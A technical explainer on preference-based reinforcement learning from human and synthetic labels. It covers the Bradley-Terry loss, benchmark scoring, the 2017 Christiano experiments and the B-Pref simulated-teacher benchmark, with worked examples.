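# Evaluating Preference-Based Reward Learning with Synthetic and Human Labels

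## How rewards are learned from preferences and how the result is scored

Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) trains an agent, such as the controller of a simulated robot, on a reward function inferred from comparisons between pieces of behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function, a formula that returns a number after every action, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A simple formula over the robot's sensors will often produce behaviour that earns a lot of reward without satisfying the person who wrote it. In PbRL, a person only has to watch two short clips of the agent and say which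 is better. A neural network then learns a reward function from a few hundred or a few thousand such answers.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of learning rewards from preferences to two papers that introduced it independently in 2011. Christiano and colleagues scaled it up to deep neural networks in 2017, and OpenAI used a later version of the method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train ChatGPT.

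In most research on continuous control, where simulated robots walk, reach or grasp, a program compares the clips instead of a person. The standard tasks come with a hand-written reward function (the task reward), so the program can compute which of two clips earned more of it. Its answer is called a synthetic label. The program is called a scripted teacher, or an oracle if it always picks the clip with more task reward. A human label comes from a person who watched both clips. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) attribute the dominance of synthetic labels to the effort of collecting human labels.

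### The training loop

The method uses two neural networks. The policy maps what the agent observes to an action, and the reward model maps an observation and an action to a number. Training repeats a cycle of five steps.

1. The agent acts in the simulator, and a buffer stores what it does. At first the policy is random. Clips of a robot twitching give a teacher little to choose between, so PEBBLE, a widely used algorithm from 2021, starts by rewarding the agent for reaching varied states.
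2. A program picks pairs of segments, which are short stretches of the stored behaviour. In Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks a segment lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 time steps. They trained three reward models side by side and chose the pairs on which the three disagreed most, though on some tasks this rule did worse than picking at random.
3. A teacher labels each pair: first better, second better, or a tie. A person may also answer "can't tell", and the pair is then of no use.
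4. An optimiser adjusts the reward model to fit all the labels so far.
5. The agent trains on the reward model's numbers with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which produces new behaviour for step 2.

The teacher sees very little of all this. In the 2017 experiments labels covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

Labels need to be collected throughout training because the agent's behaviour keeps changing. A reward model fitted to clips of a stumbling robot has not been trained on running, and an agent that maximises the model's predicted rewards can learn strange behaviour. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their synthetic labels at the start of training, results were poor. In the video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but never to score, and repeated the same volley endlessly.

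The offline setting has no such loop. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) defines it as learning from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour, with no further access to the environment. For PbRL, this means that a teacher labels pairs of segments from the recording, the reward model assigns a reward to every recorded step, and the agent trains on the result. The simulator is used again only for the final test. Fresh labels cannot correct the reward model if the agent departs from the recorded behaviour, so many offline algorithms keep the agent close to it. One practical advantage is that a single set of human labels can be reused for every method tested on the same recording, whereas in the online loop each run produces its own segments, and labels collected for one run fit the next badly.

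### From comparisons to a reward function

Step 4 needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) notes that the vast majority of PbRL methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let $\hat{R}_1$ and $\hat{R}_2$ be the reward model's predictions summed over all the time steps of segment 1 and segment 2. The model assumes that a teacher prefers segment 1 with probability

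$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\hat{R}_1}}{e^{\hat{R}_1} + e^{\hat{R}_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat{R}_1 - \hat{R}_2)}}.$$

Chess ratings work in a similar way: the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. The optimiser then makes the cross-entropy loss, added up over all labelled pairs, as small as it can:

$$L = -\big[\mu_1 \ln P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \ln P(2 \succ 1)\big].$$

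Here $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\mu_2 = 0$ if the teacher chose segment 1, $\mu_1 = 0$ and $\mu_2 = 1$ if the teacher chose segment 2, and both are 0.5 for a tie.

Suppose the predicted sums are 3 and 2. Then $P(1 \succ 2) = 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4) = 0.73$. If the teacher chose segment 1, the loss is $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$. If the teacher chose segment 2, it is $-\ln 0.27 = 1.31$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the difference between the sums has magnitude 0.27 for the first label, which pushes the sums apart, and 0.73 for the second, which pushes them together. A tie gives a loss of 0.81, which would fall to its minimum of 0.69 if the sums were equal.

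The predicted probability that one segment is preferred depends only on the difference between the two segments' summed rewards. Sums of 103 and 102 give the same probability as sums of 3 and 2, so the labels don't determine the overall level of the reward, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled it to an average of zero before training the agent. Each label also applies to a whole segment and doesn't identify which moment decided the preference, so the network has to learn this from many comparisons.

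Two assumptions in the formula fit people less well than programs. The first is that mistakes become very rare as the gap grows. At a gap of 5, the formula gives the better segment a 99.3% chance of being chosen. People make mistakes on easy pairs too, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance of a random answer. This lowers the 0.73 above to 0.71. More importantly, it caps the loss from any single label at about 3, whereas the plain formula gives a loss of 10 for one mistake at a gap of 10.

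The other assumption is that a viewer adds up reward over the clip. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) cites psychological studies that contradict this, finding that people's ratings of an experience depend heavily on its contrasts and its ending. An oracle does add up the task reward, by construction, so synthetic labels test the Bradley-Terry model in a setting where at least this assumption holds exactly.

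### The benchmark tasks

Four families of tasks recur in this literature. The oldest is the robot tasks in OpenAI Gym, which run on the MuJoCo physics engine. Hopper is a single leg, and Half-Cheetah and Walker are two-legged bodies that move in a vertical plane. *Fine-tuning Timeseries Predictors Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes their rewards as forward progress minus a penalty for effort, plus, in some cases, a bonus for a healthy posture.

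The DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl) also runs on MuJoCo but scores tasks on a uniform scale. In *DeepMind Control Suite*, Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018) kept the reward at each step between 0 and 1 in nearly all tasks and fixed the episode at 1,000 steps, so total scores run from 0 to 1,000. The walking task's reward combines terms for an upright torso, a minimum torso height and forward speed.

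Meta-World has 50 tabletop manipulation tasks. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) describes them as having a one-armed robot push, pick up or place one or two objects. Researchers usually report how often the robot succeeds.

The recordings for the offline setting come from D4RL, a collection by Fu and colleagues, and typically have a million time steps each. Names such as "hopper-medium-expert" give the robot and the quality of the recorded behaviour. Here, "medium-expert" means that half the behaviour comes from a half-trained agent and half from an expert.

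### Scores called "normalised return"

An agent's return is the total reward it collects in an episode. Raw returns are hard to compare across tasks, so papers report rescaled returns, but they use the same name for at least two rescaling methods.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark built around simulated teachers that can make mistakes, divide by the return of an agent trained directly on the task reward:

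$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{return of the PbRL agent}}{\text{return of the agent trained on the task reward}}.$$

A value of 1 means that the agent lost nothing by learning from comparisons. Values above 1 are possible. D4RL uses a scale with two fixed points:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}.$$

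A score of 0 corresponds to the return of an agent that acts at random, and 100 to the return of an expert. For the Gym robots, the expert is an agent trained with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm. For some other D4RL tasks, the expert return comes from a hand-designed controller or is an estimate of the highest possible return. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the reference returns for Half-Cheetah as −280.18 for the random agent and 12,135 for the expert. An agent with a return of 6,000 therefore scores 100 × (6,000 + 280.18) / (12,135 + 280.18), or 50.6.

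The two scales can give considerably different results. If random behaviour earns 200 on a task, the reference agent 800 and the PbRL agent 500, the PbRL agent's ratio is 0.63. Its score on a D4RL-style scale is 50, because that scale subtracts what random behaviour earns and the ratio does not.

Metcalf and colleagues compute the ratio throughout training and average the results, so an agent that learns late scores below 1 even if it finishes level with the reference. Their scores therefore measure a different quantity from B-Pref's.

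### Who labels and who grades

All of these scores come from the task reward. An experimenter could instead ask human judges to grade the agent. Two sources of labels and two kinds of grading make four possible tests.

| | Graded by the task reward | Graded by human judges |
|---|---|---|
| **Labels from the task reward** | Tests whether a method can recover a known reward function from comparisons. Example: Lee and colleagues | Tests whether the task reward describes what people want |
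| **Labels from people** | Tests whether people's choices produce behaviour that the programmer's formula also rates highly. Examples: Metcalf and colleagues; Christiano and colleagues on standard tasks | Tests whether the agent does what people had in mind. Example: the backflips of Christiano and colleagues |

The top-left test is circular because the same reward function generates the labels and scores the agent that learned from them. Metcalf and colleagues acknowledge this for the synthetic half of their own experiment. A circular test is still good for some purposes, such as finding out which of two algorithms needs fewer comparisons to recover a reward function, because the experimenter needs a known function for that. Researchers still work this way. For example, *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) tests a new method for unreliable raters with B-Pref's simulated teachers on four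 control tasks.

The top-left test cannot detect a fault in the task reward itself. The DMControl cheetah's reward depends only on its forward speed, rising in proportion to it up to 10 metres per second. If one cheetah gallops and another slides along on its back at the same speed, an oracle rates them equally, and they get the same final score. Tassa and colleagues note that their humanoid can solve its tasks by running backwards or sideways. A person asked to judge "running" might well object, but no person takes part in this test. Having people watch the finished agents (top right) would make the final score independent of the task reward. It would also take little human effort, since nobody would have to label anything during training.

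Learning from human labels and scoring the result with the task reward creates the opposite problem, because raters are judged against a formula they never saw. The Gym rewards penalise large torques, which are invisible in a video, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty. They also gave raters written priorities, for instance that the hopper should above all move to the right, with height as the tie-breaker. Such instructions make the score fairer, but they also make the rater more like a slow and noisy copy of the task reward.

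When the task reward matches raters' preferences less closely, a low score is hard to interpret. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 108.1 with a scripted teacher and 90.8 with human labels on one Walker recording. The raters may have made mistakes, or they may have preferred a gait that earns less task reward, and we can't tell which from the score alone. A high score can also be misleading. In Metcalf and colleagues' experiment, an agent that learned "walk" from human labels actually ran, with both feet off the ground, and the task reward has no term for that difference.

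When people both label and judge, neither problem arises, and the experimenter can choose behaviour for which no formula exists. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), for example, taught the Walker to do the splits. However, the results have no common scale. Often the evidence is a video and the experimenters' own opinion of it, which another laboratory cannot easily compare with its own results.

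### Why researchers use synthetic labels

The usual reason for using synthetic labels is cost. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (2026) describes human annotation as expensive and hard to scale. For a single training run, that seems overstated. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

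The cost of human labels grows with the number of runs, and each condition needs several runs because results vary between seeds. A design on the scale of B-Pref, with two algorithms, four tasks, six kinds of teacher and ten runs of each combination, requires 480 runs. If people supplied 1,000 labels per run at four seconds a label, they would spend 533 hours watching clips. At the same wage, that would cost only about $4,000, which many laboratories could pay. The delay looks like the harder constraint, because a developer who changes the algorithm wants to repeat the comparison the same day. Lee and colleagues give the need to evaluate candidate algorithms quickly as their reason for simulating the teacher.

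Synthetic labels are also repeatable, because another laboratory can run the same program and get the same label for every pair. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) cites reproducibility and scale as its reasons for generating preferences automatically. Finally, synthetic labels come from a known reward function. When an agent fails, the experimenter can compare the reward model with that function to see whether the fault lies in the reward model or in the agent's training. With human labels, the experimenter has no true function to compare against.

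Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, accept these advantages and want every evaluation to include synthetic labels, but not to rely on them alone. They list several things that such labels miss, including fatigue, distraction, delay, misunderstood instructions and disagreement between raters. A programmer can imitate some of this by adding errors to the teacher. The dependence on a task reward is harder to avoid, because a scripted teacher can only label tasks that already have a reward function, and PbRL is meant for tasks that don't have one.

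## The 2017 experiments: 700 human labels against a synthetic oracle

In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots on human labels and, for comparison, on synthetic labels from an oracle. They scored all the agents on the task reward. *rl-teacher*, a public implementation of their method, still presents synthetic labels as a "sanity check" to run before asking people. Many later papers use synthetic labels as the main test. For instance, the main experiments in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) use only an oracle. We can partly judge from the 2017 data how well such an oracle substitutes for a person.

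### Five ways to train the same robot

The eight tasks came from OpenAI Gym. Besides Hopper, Walker and Half-Cheetah, they included Ant (a four-legged body), Swimmer, Reacher (an arm that must keep its tip near a target) and two tasks in which a cart balances a single or double pendulum. On each task, Christiano and colleagues trained agents with 700 queries to people, with 350, 700 or 1,400 queries to an oracle, and by ordinary reinforcement learning on the task reward. A quarter of the comparisons showed clips of an untrained policy. The rest came at a falling rate, which halved over the first two million time steps.

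In several Gym tasks the episode ends when the robot falls over, so an agent can learn that falling is bad without ever seeing the task reward. Christiano and colleagues also removed this hint by letting the episodes continue and adding a penalty to the task reward instead, so the agent could learn about the penalty only through labels.

Most of the human labels came from contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm. They compared 1.5-second clips and averaged 3 to 5 seconds per answer. At that pace, 700 answers take between 35 and 58 minutes. Each of the paper's experiments with people took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The written instructions were to choose the clip in which "better things happen", judging only by events visible in the clip, and they included a rule for each robot.

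| Task | Rule for the rater | Who labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, Walker | Move the centre of the body to the right; height breaks ties | Contractors |
| Swimmer | Move to the right as fast as possible | Contractors |
| Half-Cheetah | Move to the right as fast as possible | An author |
| Ant | Stand upright, or failing that keep the body high; speed to the right breaks ties | Contractors |
| Reacher | Keep the tip near the target; a steady middling distance beats near-then-far | An author |
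| Pendulum | Point roughly upwards | Contractors |
| Double pendulum | Point both parts upwards, with the cart near the centre; a steady middling height beats high-then-low | Contractors |

Most of these rules describe the task reward in words, but a few add to it. For example, the tip might stay 10 cm from the target throughout one Reacher clip, and in another spend half the clip on the target and half 20 cm away. If reward falls in proportion to distance, both clips earn the same total and a synthetic oracle labels them a tie, but a rater who follows the rule picks the steady clip.

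The human raters may also have provided fewer usable labels than the oracle. The oracle can label every query, but a rater's "can't tell" produced no label. The Pendulum instructions warned raters to expect many such cases because the pendulum was often off the side of the screen. The paper reports 700 queries but not how many of them produced a label.

### Human labels were half as efficient or better

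Christiano and colleagues report that with 700 labels they could nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks. Training on a learned reward was less stable and more variable, but reached a comparable average. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. "Half as efficient" means that 700 human labels achieved about as much as 350 synthetic ones, the smallest synthetic budget. The paper shows the robot results as learning curves and gives no table of final scores, so this range is best read as a rough summary of the graphs.

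More strangely, agents trained on 1,400 synthetic labels did slightly better than agents trained on the task reward itself. The labels were all computed from that reward, so they can't contain any information about the task that the reward lacks. One of the paper's reviewers called the result "highly unexpected" and wanted a more rigorous analysis.

Christiano and colleagues' explanation is that the learned reward may be better shaped. Reward shaping means adding rewards for intermediate steps, so that an agent gets feedback before the final outcome. Because each label covers a whole segment, the reward model may assign some reward to the movements that usually come just before the rewarded ones, which could make learning easier for the agent.

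This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The agents that learned from labels also received an entropy bonus (a bonus for varied actions), which Christiano and colleagues had adjusted because the reward changes during training, and they learned from rewards on a different scale. Christiano and colleagues name both as possible causes in the published version of the paper. Any of the three could produce a small advantage, so the result is weak evidence that comparisons make a better training signal than the reward they came from. The comparison between human and synthetic labels is less affected, since both kinds of agent used the same algorithm.

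### Why human labels won on Ant

Ant was the only one of the eight tasks where human labels clearly outperformed synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues attributed this to the instruction to prefer an upright robot. The task reward also included a simple bonus for being upright, but they found it less useful.

The reward in the standard version of the task may explain why. According to Gymnasium's *Ant* documentation, which covers the maintained successor of the Gym task, the robot earns 1 point per time step for being "healthy", plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus penalties for effort and contact. The robot is "healthy" if the centre of its torso is between 0.2 and 1.0 metres above the ground, whichever way up it is. Until the current version, a bug gave the robot the bonus on every step, whatever its height.

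Ignoring the costs, an upright Ant that walks at 0.2 metres per second earns 30 × 1.2 = 36 points in a clip of 30 time steps, or 1.5 seconds. An Ant that moves along on its back at 0.5 metres per second, with its torso within the permitted heights, earns 30 × 1.5 = 45, so the oracle prefers it. A contractor who follows the instructions prefers the upright Ant, because speed counts only when both robots are upright or neither is. If getting upright helps an agent walk fast later, an agent trained on the contractor's labels learns to do so sooner, and eventually scores higher on the oracle's reward than one trained on the oracle's labels.

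The people labeling Ant therefore had advice that the oracle lacked. OpenAI's blog post about the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), attributes some of the wins for human feedback to the fact that "the human shapes the reward better" than whoever wrote the task reward. On Ant, that credit seems to belong to whoever wrote the instructions. The contractors applied a rule that a programmer could also have given to the oracle, which has access to the robot's orientation in the simulator. A fair comparison would need a second oracle, programmed to prefer upright robots first and fast ones second, to test whether human judgement added anything beyond the rule. The paper doesn't include this condition, so the Ant result shows that a good hint can help, but not whether people label better than programs.

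Hints of this kind are not safe in general. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that an added reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if it equals the change in some "potential" from one state to the next. A bonus of that form would reward the Ant for getting up and penalize it for falling over. The instruction instead favours every clip in which the robot is upright, even if it is standing still, so a reward model that learned this too well could produce an Ant that never walks. The speed tie-breaker makes that outcome less likely. Raters who shape the reward without such guidance can make results worse. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) found human labels better than synthetic ones in one game out of nine and clearly worse in three, and they attributed the worse results largely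 to raters' attempts at shaping.

People might also shape the reward without meaning to. Another reviewer of Christiano and colleagues' paper suspected that raters judge a clip partly by where it is heading. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, work out what would follow if raters judged by regret, meaning how far each action falls short of the best one available. In their example, two short clips come from a task that deducts 1 point per step. Both clips lose 2 points, so an oracle's label would be a tie, but most people would prefer the first clip because it follows the best route, while the second wastes 4 points' worth of progress.

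A reward model fitted to such preferences approximates the "advantage" of each action, which is zero for the best action and negative for the others. This reward is extremely well-shaped because it gives the agent immediate feedback on each action. The argument may apply to the 2017 contractors, although they were told to judge only what they saw. It can't explain why the 1,400 synthetic labels succeeded, because that oracle only added up reward.

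### The assumed 10% of random answers

To allow for a constant rate of slips, even on easy pairs, Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. If $P$ is the Bradley-Terry probability that a rater prefers a given segment, the adjusted probability is

$$P' = 0.9P + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.9P + 0.05.$$

A random answer is right half the time, so this amounts to a 5% error rate on obvious pairs. The adjustment matters most when a rater gets one of these pairs wrong. Suppose the reward model scores one segment 5 higher than the other and the rater picks the lower-scoring one. Under the plain formula, the gradient of the loss with respect to that gap has magnitude 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. Under the adjusted formula it is 0.11, which reduces the mistake's influence on the reward model to about a ninth.

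The paper gives no measurement to support the 10% figure. Christiano and colleagues tested other parts of the algorithm by removing them one at a time, but they never removed this one, and they ran all of those tests with synthetic labels, which contain no mistakes. In the later Atari work, Ibarz and colleagues observed mistake rates of 5% to 10%. That corresponds to random answers 10% to 20% of the time, so the 2017 assumption looks about right or a little low.

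The allowance for slips covers only random error, though. A contractor who prefers the slow upright Ant to the fast inverted one contradicts the task reward, and will do so again on the next such pair. On Ant, learning from these preferences improved the reward model. Contradictions can also be far more common than 10%. In an extreme case, *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels contradict the task reward on 60% of pairs in one dataset of a simulated hand handling a pen, and on 55% in another. The paper treats these contradictions as noise. But random labels would contradict the reward on only about half of pairs, so the 60% rate probably has a systematic cause, either in what the raters preferred or in how the dataset recorded it.

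### One run for each human curve

In the robot experiments, the curves for synthetic labels and for the task reward each average five runs, while each human curve is a single run. Training on learned rewards was also less stable than training on the task reward, so a gap between the human and synthetic curves on any one task could be due to the seed. Four more human runs on all eight tasks would have needed 22,400 labels, or about 25 hours of work at four seconds each. That would have cost around $180 at the US minimum wage, so money was probably not the obstacle. Finding people to label at the right moments during training may have been harder. An author labelled Reacher and Half-Cheetah because of time constraints, according to the paper.

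The results on those two tasks provide little evidence about non-experts, because an author knows the task reward and what the algorithm does with each answer. This knowledge may hardly matter for Half-Cheetah, where anyone can see which robot is moving faster. Reacher requires finer judgements, so an informed rater could have a real advantage.

On Hopper, one contractor did not keep to the labelling schedule, which made the agent's progress irregular. Contractors on the other tasks also worked at uneven rates, while the oracle answered every query immediately, so the human labels differed from the synthetic ones in timing as well as content. Some of the lost efficiency may come from labels that arrived late or in bunches, in which case "half as efficient" understates the quality of the raters' judgement.

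The best-supported finding is that people without expertise can train these robots with about an hour of comparisons. A single success per task is enough to show that it can be done, and contractors succeeded on six different tasks, which would be hard to attribute to lucky seeds. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes the robot results as comparable to standard reinforcement learning, and the data support that. The efficiency range is usable as a rough figure for the tasks as a group, but it is too uncertain to show which robots people label well or badly. For Ant, the paper calls the human advantage significant but reports no statistical test, and a second human run might have shown a much smaller gap.

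## B-Pref: simulated teachers that make mistakes

The human contractors in 2017 made mistakes, left some pairs unanswered and followed rules that the oracle did not have. In 2021 Lee and colleagues tried to simulate some of this behavior. Their benchmark, B-Pref, combines four control tasks with six simulated teachers. One teacher is the oracle, and each of the others differs from it in a single way. Researchers still often use B-Pref's error models to make synthetic labels resemble human ones.

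### Why neither raters nor a perfect oracle would do

Lee and colleagues accept that real human feedback would be a better test, but it is too slow for a standard benchmark. A single run on their manipulation tasks uses up to 20,000 labels, or 22 hours of a rater's time at four seconds each. Nobody can observe a rater's own reward function either, so with human labels the benchmark would have no agreed number for scoring the agents.

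Earlier papers had used a perfect oracle, which avoids both problems. Lee and colleagues objected that people are not perfectly rational. An algorithm that learns well from flawless labels may fail when a tenth of them are wrong, and a test with an oracle cannot reveal this. Lee and colleagues therefore still based every label on the task reward but added errors.

### How SimTeacher labels a pair

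One program, SimTeacher, plays all six teachers. It takes two segments and five parameters, and works through four steps.

1. **Skip.** It adds up the task reward in each segment. If even the higher sum is below the skip threshold $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, it returns no label. This stands for a rater who sees nothing worth choosing in either clip.
2. **Tie.** If the two sums differ by less than the tie threshold $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, it labels the pair a tie.
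3. **Choice.** Otherwise it draws a preference at random, using the probability below.
4. **Slip.** With probability $\epsilon$, the error rate, it reverses the preference it has just drawn.

For segments A and B of $H$ time steps each, with task reward $r_t$ at step $t$, the probability in step 3 is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta S_A}}{e^{\beta S_A} + e^{\beta S_B}}, \qquad S = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r_t.$$

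The rationality constant $\beta$ controls how reliably the teacher picks the segment with the higher sum. At $\beta = 0$ the teacher picks either segment with equal probability, and as $\beta$ grows it comes closer to always picking the one with the higher sum. The discount $\gamma$ controls how much the early steps of a segment count. All steps count equally at $\gamma = 1$, but at $\gamma = 0.9$ the last seven steps of a 50-step segment carry more than half of the total weight.

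Suppose segment A has step rewards of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1, and segment B has 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A's rewards fall over time, while B's rise. The unweighted sums are 1.6 for A and 1.5 for B. The six teachers label this pair as follows.

| Teacher | Change from the oracle | Label for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None ($\beta \to \infty$, $\gamma = 1$, $\epsilon = 0$, both thresholds 0) | A, by 1.6 to 1.5 |
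| Stoc | $\beta = 1$ | A with probability 0.525, otherwise B |
| Mistake | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | A 90% of the time, otherwise B |
| Myopic | $\gamma = 0.9$ | B, by 1.43 to 1.36 |
| Equal | Tie threshold above 0 (here 0.2) | Tie |
| Skip | Skip threshold above 0 (here 2) | No label |

For Myopic, A's discounted sum is 0.81 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.36, and B's is 0.81 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.43. For Stoc, the probability of preferring A is $1/(1 + e^{-0.1})$, which comes from the Bradley-Terry model with the task reward in place of the learned one. Stoc is therefore the only teacher whose labels come from exactly the model the learner assumes.

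The example uses fixed thresholds, but in the experiments they rise as the agent improves. Lee and colleagues set both to a tenth of what the current agent earns in an average segment. If a Walker agent collects 600 points per 1,000-step episode, it averages 30 per 50-step segment, and the threshold is 3. Equal then declares a tie when two segments are within 3 points of each other, and Skip discards a pair when both earn less than 3. This makes Skip much more lenient than the example suggests. With rewards of at most 1 per step, the threshold for a three-step segment would be at most 0.3, so Skip would keep the pair.

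Lee and colleagues scaled the thresholds this way because tasks differ in the size of their rewards. They left $\beta$ at 1 for every task, although its effect also depends on reward size. If every reward in the example were ten times larger, the gap would be 1 instead of 0.1, and Stoc would pick A 73% of the time, even though the behaviour in the clips would be the same. Meta-World's rewards go up to 10 per step and DMControl's only to 1, so Stoc makes considerably fewer mistakes on the manipulation tasks than on the walking ones.

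### What wrong labels did to PEBBLE and PrefPPO

B-Pref's tasks are Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk from DMControl, and Button Press and Sweep Into from Meta-World. Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms on them, PrefPPO and PEBBLE. PrefPPO is their version of Christiano and colleagues' method. It uses a newer reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, which learns only from the current policy's behaviour and then discards it. PEBBLE keeps and reuses old behaviour, so it needs less interaction with the simulator, and it recomputes all stored rewards whenever the reward model changes. To make the comparison fair, Lee and colleagues gave both algorithms PEBBLE's initial exploration phase and chose pairs for both by disagreement between reward models.

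Over ten runs per condition, PEBBLE beat PrefPPO on most tasks, with the largest gaps in manipulation. Both did fairly well with Oracle, Equal and Skip, whose labels are never wrong, but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. Lee and colleagues plot these scores as interquartile means, which average the middle half of the runs, but do not tabulate them. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) reran both algorithms with B-Pref's code and published the numbers in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*. These are PEBBLE's normalised returns, again from ten runs but averaged over training. Cheetah-run is an additional task.

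| Task (labels) | Oracle | Mistake | Stoc | Myopic | Equal | Skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk (500) | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Cheetah-run (500) | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Button Press (5,000) | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Sweep Into (10,000) | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.33 |

The standard deviations are between 0.12 and 0.25, so a difference of less than about 0.15 between two scores could easily be chance. There is still fairly good evidence that Mistake lowers performance, because it scores below Oracle on all four tasks. The evidence from PrefPPO is cleaner. On Walker-walk with 500 labels, PrefPPO scored 0.95 with Oracle, 0.88 with Stoc and 0.83 with Mistake, with standard deviations below 0.1. Mistake also scored lower than Oracle on this task at all five label budgets from 50 to 1,000.

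The results for Stoc are less consistent. It hurt PEBBLE on Cheetah-run, but on Sweep Into it scored 0.51 against the oracle's 0.28. Large rewards on that task make Stoc almost an oracle, except on very close pairs, so a real advantage of this size would be surprising. With 20,000 labels the order reverses, to 0.47 for Stoc and 0.53 for the oracle, so luck probably explains much of the first difference.

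Lee and colleagues also tried replacing labels of 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05, following what they took to be Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers. They found only marginal gains for PEBBLE with the Mistake teacher. But the 2017 formula softens the reward model's prediction rather than the label, which cut the influence of a mistake on an obvious pair to about a ninth. Softening the label would only cut the gradient for the same mistake from 0.99 to 0.94, so the mistake would keep nearly all its influence. The marginal gains are therefore little evidence against the 2017 formula.

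### Why ties and skipped pairs helped on Quadruped

On Quadruped, the harder of the two walking tasks, Equal and Skip beat Oracle. Lee and colleagues do not explain this result. Equal may do better because a tie shows that two segments have similar rewards, which the oracle's label does not. The oracle gives the same label whether segment A leads by 0.1 points or by 20. If the reward model already predicts equal sums for two nearly equal segments, the oracle's label still pushes the predicted sums apart, with a gradient of 0.5, while a tie leaves them unchanged.

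In Metcalf and colleagues' results on Walker-walk, PEBBLE also scored higher with Equal than with Oracle at all five label budgets, although some of the gaps are tiny. Another experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that queries that end in ties are still useful. On Quadruped, selecting the pairs the reward model was least certain about produced more ties than selecting pairs at random, but also better agents.

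It is harder to explain why Skip helps. Lee and colleagues describe it in their results as skipping pairs with similar behaviour, whereas SimTeacher discards pairs in which both segments score badly. These descriptions overlap. If rewards are never negative and both sums are below 3, the sums are also within 3 of each other, so Equal would have labelled every such pair a tie. Skip may therefore help for a related reason, by removing some of the close pairs for which the oracle always picks a winner.

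Two of the five "irrationalities" improved on the oracle. When two clips are about equally good, a rater who says so gives a better answer than one who always picks a winner. It seems odd to count that answer as a human failing that algorithms need to withstand.

### How well the errors stand in for people

Lee and colleagues chose B-Pref's errors and their sizes. They cite general work on human irrationality, but they fitted none of the parameters to human labels. Some of the choices look reasonable. An error rate of 10% is at the top of the range that Ibarz and colleagues observed in their Atari raters, and Myopic's emphasis on endings matches what psychologists have found in human judgement. Changing one parameter at a time also makes it possible to tell which error harmed learning. But a real rater may be short-sighted, careless and undecided in one session, and Lee and colleagues concede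 that possibly no single teacher matches real behaviour. They note that SimTeacher can combine the errors, but they did not test combinations.

A more serious limitation is that all six teachers base their labels on the same task reward. Mistake and Stoc are still more likely to pick the segment with more task reward, so their errors cancel out as labels accumulate. If Mistake labelled the same pair three times, the majority would be right 97% of the time. Myopic does repeat its errors on a given pair, but the reward model scores each step without using its position in the segment. A movement that ends one segment will fall in the middle of another, so much of this bias should average out too. With enough labels, a good algorithm should recover something close to the task reward from any of the six teachers.

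The contractors who labelled Ant in 2017 followed a rule of putting upright robots first. No setting of SimTeacher's parameters produces that pattern, short of an error rate so high that the teacher gets everything else wrong as well. More labels from such a rater would take the reward model further from the task reward, which B-Pref would score as a failure even though it is the correct outcome if the rater is right about what people want.

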